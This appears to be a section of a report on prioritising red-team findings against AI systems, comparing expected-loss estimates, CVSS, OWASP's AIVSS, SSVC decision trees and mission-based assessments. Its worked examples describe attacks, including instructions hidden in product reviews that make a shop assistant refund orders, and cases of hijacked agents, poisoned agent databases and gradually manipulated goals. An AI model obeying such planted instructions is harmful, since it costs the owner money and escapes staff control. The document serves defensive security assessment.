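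- The detector's performance without an attack, at the same distances and in the same light. Otherwise the agency might blame the tarpaulin for trucks that the detector would have missed anyway.
- The timing of the errors. The agency needs to know whether the detector misses scattered frames or loses the truck for a minute at a time, and whether this happens while the rangers can still reach the road.
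- The result of each error. Testers can make the detector miss trucks on purpose and count how many the heat camera, the operator and the rangers still catch. This doesn't require a working attack, so the agency can do much of it in a simulator.
- Complete missions with the real tarpaulin and the same missions without it. These would reveal effects on other parts of the system, and would show whether the simulator was right.

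Equivalent tests for an AI agent would record whether the agent finished the user's task while under attack, whether it completed the harmful action, and whether anyone noticed in time to reverse that action.

The number of tests needed depends on what failure rate the owner can tolerate. If 300 missions pass without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 missions without a failure. A field exercise such as SABER could not include nearly that many, so most of them would have to be simulated.

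People are the hardest part to simulate. An operator who knows a test is under way will probably watch the screen more closely than one on an ordinary night shift. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) recommend using red teaming to find failures and field testing to learn to what extent they occur in regular use. The forest agency could do this by occasionally removing a truck from the detector's results during normal patrols, with a supervisor ready to step in, and recording whether the operator notices the truck.

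## Ranking findings by their effect on the mission

An automated test can find and confirm hundreds of weaknesses when the system's owner has only enough engineers to fix a few each week. Sorting the weaknesses by attack success rate, which the test has already measured, is easy but can put the repairs in the wrong order.

### Expected loss

Suppose testers find two weaknesses in the shop's support assistant, and the owner measures the mission by monthly profit.

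- Finding A: a customer can talk the assistant into revealing the secret discount code. The attack works 85% of the time, and each success costs 1% of the month's profit.
- Finding B: instructions hidden in a product review make the assistant refund recent orders. The attack works 10% of the time. Staff notice half of the successful attacks in time to stop the payments, and each of the others costs 60% of the month's profit.

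If an attack succeeds with probability *s*, staff reverse a success with probability *r*, and an unreversed success costs *c*, then

expected loss per attempt = *s* × (1 − *r*) × *c*.

This gives 0.85 × 1 × 1% = 0.85% for A and 0.1 × 0.5 × 60% = 3% for B. A ranks first by success rate, but an attempt at B harms the shop about 3.5 times as much on average.

The order also depends on how often people try each attack. Anyone who chats with the assistant can try A, while B requires an attacker to realise that the assistant reads reviews.

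| Attempts at A per month | Attempts at B per month | Expected loss from A | Expected loss from B | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.85% | 3% | B |
| 10 | 1 | 8.5% | 3% | A |
| 10 | 4 | 8.5% | 12% | B |

A does more total harm than B only if people try it more than about 3.5 times as often. The number of attempts is usually the hardest to estimate, because a new product has no history of attacks and one popular post could change the number overnight. The table also uses the same cost for every success, but the shop would probably change the code or switch off refunds after the first one.

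An owner may have good reasons to change this order. The shop might survive sixty leaks spread over several years but not one month without most of its profit, so it could fix B first even if the expected losses were equal. Repair time matters too. If A takes an hour to fix and B takes two weeks, the engineers should probably fix A first.

### CVSS and software flaws

Many organisations use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to decide which flaws to fix first, as Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019) note in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*. CVSS scores each flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Assessors first describe how hard the attack is, including whether it works over the internet, what privileges it requires and whether a user has to take part. They then rate the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high. In version 4.0, they rate this harm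 separately for the system the attacker breaks into and for the systems connected to it.

Version 4.0 sorts the possible combinations of answers into groups, which experts ranked by severity. The score is based on this ranking rather than on a simple sum.

A CVSS score can differ greatly from a finding's effect on the mission. In a hypothetical case from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an AI agent at a water treatment plant, and the agent shuts off a city's water. The case scores 6.9, or medium severity, partly because the attacker needs local network access and high privileges. CVSS also has no rating above "high" for lost availability, so a city without water gets the same availability rating as a shop without its chatbot. Organisations can adjust scores for their own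 circumstances, but published scores usually omit this adjustment.

CVSS has no metric for attack success rate. Assessors can only rate attack complexity as low or high, which poorly describes a prompt injection that works one time in ten.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, scored 56 published attacks on language models with CVSS and other established schemes. They used the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) to measure how much the scores differed between attacks. The scores barely varied, so they would be little help in choosing what to fix first. They attribute this to scoring factors that depend on context or allow only a few fixed answers. The choice of attacks may also have contributed, because an attack described in a research paper isn't tied to a particular owner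 or mission, so an assessor has little context to score.

### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adjusts CVSS for AI agents. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, as Huang announced in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). The idea is that a flaw does more damage in a program that can plan, remember and act. If *C* is the CVSS 4.0 score, then

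uplift = (10 − *C*) × (*F*/10) × *T*,

AIVSS = (*C* + uplift) × *M*.

*F* is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They cover the agent's autonomy, tools, control by natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changes of identity, links to other agents and ability to modify itself. For autonomy, an agent scores 0 if a person approves every action, 0.5 if it acts alone only where little is at stake, and 1 if it acts alone in live or critical systems.

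*T* is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if someone has a working demonstration, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* is 1 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. In the water case, *F* is 7.5, *T* is 0.97 and *M* is 1. The uplift is 3.1 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 2.3, which raises the score from 6.9 to 9.2.

OWASP works through ten such cases, including these five:

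| Case | CVSS | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker takes over an agent that directs other agents | 9.4 (critical) | 10.0 (critical) |
| Agent keeps an administrator's login from an earlier session | 8.7 (high) | 9.7 (critical) |
| Agent shuts off a city's water | 6.9 (medium) | 9.2 (critical) |
| Employee plants false material in an agent's database | 5.8 (medium) | 8.9 (high) |
| Attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal | 2.1 (low) | 7.1 (high) |

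AIVSS corrects the low rating of the water case, but it also scores nearly all the other cases higher. CVSS rates three of the ten cases critical, three high, three medium and one low. AIVSS rates seven critical and three high. OWASP advises assessors to treat scores in the same severity band as equivalent, so the seven critical cases tie for first place.

OWASP says the uplift can significantly change the order of findings, but in its examples only two cases swap places, and both end up in the critical band. The order may change even less for findings on a single agent, because most of the ten factors describe the agent rather than the attack. If two findings share the same values of *F*, *T* and *M*, the one with the higher CVSS score always ranks higher. AIVSS would therefore probably keep the CVSS order for findings A and B.

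*T* does little to separate the findings of an automated red team, because every successful attack is a working demonstration and so has a *T* of either 0.97 or 1. *M* has a much larger effect. It is 0.67 for a finding behind strong safeguards, which limits the score to at most 6.7. Such a finding can never be rated "high", however much harm would follow if the safeguards failed. OWASP calls the 0.67 value provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards work.

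When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP recommends restricting the agent instead of patching the flaw. This is sensible for prompt injection, which may never have a complete fix, but the formula is weak evidence for it. In the last case in the table, the formula would still give 6.3 if the CVSS score fell to zero. An owner who removed a flaw completely should not still have a medium-severity finding.

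### SSVC, a decision tree

Spring and colleagues, then at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, proposed replacing the score with a decision tree called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has its own version for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, which ranks a flaw by how exploiting it would affect the particular organisation.

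An assessor answers a few questions about a flaw, such as whether attackers already exploit it, how much control it gives them and how it affects the mission. According to Radical Notion's *What is SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization)?*, the answers lead to one of four outcomes. From least to most urgent, they are Track, Track*, Attend and Act.

A much simplified tree for the shop, with invented rules, might use only two questions:

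| Is anyone using the attack? | Low mission impact | Medium mission impact | High mission impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known attack | Track | Track | Track* |
| Working demonstration | Track | Track* | Attend |
| In use | Attend | Attend | Act |

The testers have demonstrated both findings. A has a low impact and gets Track, while B has a high impact and gets Attend. Ranking them by expected loss gives the same order, but this method didn't require anyone to estimate a percentage. If customers start exploiting A, it moves up to Attend and ties with B. The shop would then have to estimate how often each attack happens or break the tie another way.

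CERT/CC is the Software Engineering Institute's centre for coordinating responses to software flaws. Its *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* encourages organisations to build their own decision trees but advises them to keep the standard questions, definitions and possible answers. Two organisations that follow this advice can compare their answers even if they act on them differently. The shop might also do better with one of the institute's other trees than with CISA's, which CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* recommends to organisations that have to consider the effects on at least one other organisation.

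Most low-priority flaws still get repaired. Some decision trees have an outcome called Defer, which CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* defines as not acting at present. Many organisations will want to fix such flaws within perhaps 90 days.

A decision tree's main weakness is that it groups very different findings together. CISA's *SSVC Calculator* counts harm as irreversible if multiple deaths are likely or if the flaw destroys the whole physical system that the software belongs to. Read literally, this would put the loss of a cheap survey drone on the same level as several deaths. A tree with four outcomes also cannot put 200 findings in order, though it may be enough to decide which 20 the engineers should look at this week.

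### Starting from the mission

US defence testers also work in the other direction, from the mission to the parts of the system, in what they call a mission-based cyber risk assessment. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, argues that complex systems need a structured assessment that starts with the functions the mission depends on. Starting with individual flaws does not scale to a large system that faces many kinds of threat.

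Under Department of Defense guidance, the assessment also draws on five other planning activities, in which testers examine the security requirements, current threats, the places where an attacker could get in, the importance of each part and the results of earlier tests. CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, gives the example of an emergency response system whose three missions are to provide communications, manage a fleet of vehicles and manage the response to an emergency. The aim is to keep the mission going even if an attacker gets into the system.

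The forest agency could do the same with its drone. Its mission is to stop the thieves' trucks, which requires spotting a truck, telling the rangers and reaching the road in time. With the detector and heat camera from the earlier example, rangers stop 97% of uncovered trucks. The agency can then work out what it would lose if each part stopped working:

| Part that fails | Task it supports | Trucks stopped | Loss |
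|---|---|---|---|
| Heat camera | Spotting the truck | 90% | 7 points |
| Detector | Spotting the truck | 70% | 27 points |
| Map that shows alerts to rangers | Telling the rangers | 0% | 97 points |

The agency should start by testing the map, which is ordinary software. A team that began with a list of attacks on the detector might never have looked at the map. An AI component can also do harm while it is working, for example by sending the only patrol car after a truck that does not exist. The agency should therefore add a row for each kind of wrong output as well as for each failure.

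The Cyber Table Top is a common form of mission-based assessment. *The DoW Cyber Table Top Guide V3.1* (2026), from the Department of War (the Department of Defense's name since 2025), describes it as a wargame-like exercise that explores how cyberattacks would affect a system's ability to carry out its mission. The guide warns that finding vulnerabilities late leads to expensive design changes, vulnerable systems in the field, or both. Because the exercise is a discussion, it can take place before there is a system to attack. The Department of Defense's *Cyber Table Top Methodology in Test and Evaluation* adds that the exercises help technical staff and the people who run missions understand each other's work.

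The numbers from a discussion are still estimates. Participants may be confident that an operator would notice a false alert, but only a test can show how often operators notice one.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published in October, makes impact assessment the sixth of eight phases, after planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation and persistence, and before reporting and remediation. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, a July draft had testers assess impact by recording what data an attack exposed, how far the damage spread and how severe it was on a consistent scale.

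Assessing impact as a separate phase should stop testers from reporting only a success rate. But exposed data and the spread of damage are facts about the system, and the owner still has to translate them into lost sales or missed trucks. Because the phase comes late, the team may spend most of its budget on attacks like finding A if nobody has discussed the mission during planning.

### What a program can fill in

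Each part of the expected-loss calculation needs some human input, but the amount varies.

| Input | What a program can supply | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Repeated attempts and a count of successes | Checks on the judge's verdicts |
| Chance of recovery | The time between an attack and the first response in an exercise | Realistic working conditions, and a deadline after which recovery is too late |
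| Loss | A list of the orders refunded or trucks missed | What each one is worth to the owner |
| Number of attempts | Counts from the logs of a system in use | A judgement about who would attack, and why |

Programs such as the platform of Dheekonda and colleagues already label the severity of findings. But a chat log doesn't show how much profit a shop makes or whether its bank will reverse a payment. The success rate of an attack isn't enough to estimate the loss either, since attacks that often fooled a stop-sign detector sometimes had no effect on the car.

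A program can make estimating easier for people by calculating which estimates would change the ranking. With equal numbers of attempts, B ranks above A unless B costs less than 17% of the month's profit or staff catch more than about 86% of the successful attacks. The owner may not know whether B would cost 40% or 70%, but can probably say that it would cost more than 17%. If an estimate could fall on either side of its threshold, the owner knows to measure it next.

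AIVSS is easier to automate than a mission-based assessment. OWASP provides a standard format for machine-readable reports, and a program could read several of the ten factors from an agent's configuration, such as which tools it can call and whether it keeps memories between sessions. But if nobody provides evidence about the safeguards, AIVSS treats them as weak or missing, so a fully automatic report would tend to rate well-protected agents too severely. OWASP also expects the owner to explain how important the agent is to the business and what level of risk is acceptable.

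Choosing the weights also takes human judgement. AIVSS gives each of the ten factors the same weight, so it treats full autonomy as no worse than full opacity. An owner could change the weights, but doing so could change the order of repair, much as different weights can change a red team's score under DARPA's ARTE metric.

### Whether assessors agree

A ranking is less useful if two competent assessors would produce different ones. In AIVSS, a small difference of opinion can change a finding's severity rating. For the assistant whose goal gradually changes, OWASP gives a full point for self-modification. But its scoring guide gives half a point to agents that can change their own instructions or settings but not their tools or code, and an assessor could reasonably put this assistant in that group. The score would then fall from 7.1 to 6.7, moving the finding from high to medium severity.

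OWASP's evidence on this is indirect. In December 2025 it asked project contributors to rank its ten risk categories by severity. They put access control violations first, closely followed by unsafe interaction with critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals. In OWASP's worked examples, which apply the scoring formula to one case from each category, the goal manipulation case has the lowest score. The two results are not directly comparable, because the contributors ranked whole categories.

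The average ratings for the ten categories covered only 31% of the scale. OWASP takes this as support for its method because it considers the risks closely connected. But averages also bunch together when people disagree. If half the contributors rate a risk 2 out of 10 and half rate it 8, the average is 5, just as if everyone had rated it 5. The survey did not ask people to score the same finding independently, so it cannot show whether they would agree.

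Spring and colleagues presented SSVC as a hypothesis and invited others to test it. In a longer report, the Software Engineering Institute lists more testing of the decision trees as future work. A useful test for AI findings would be to have several assessors rate the same 50 findings and count how often they agree on the severity band or outcome. Half of the assessors could come from the team that runs the mission and half from outside. If the two groups ranked the repairs in the same order, the owner could safely leave more of the ranking to outsiders or to a program.
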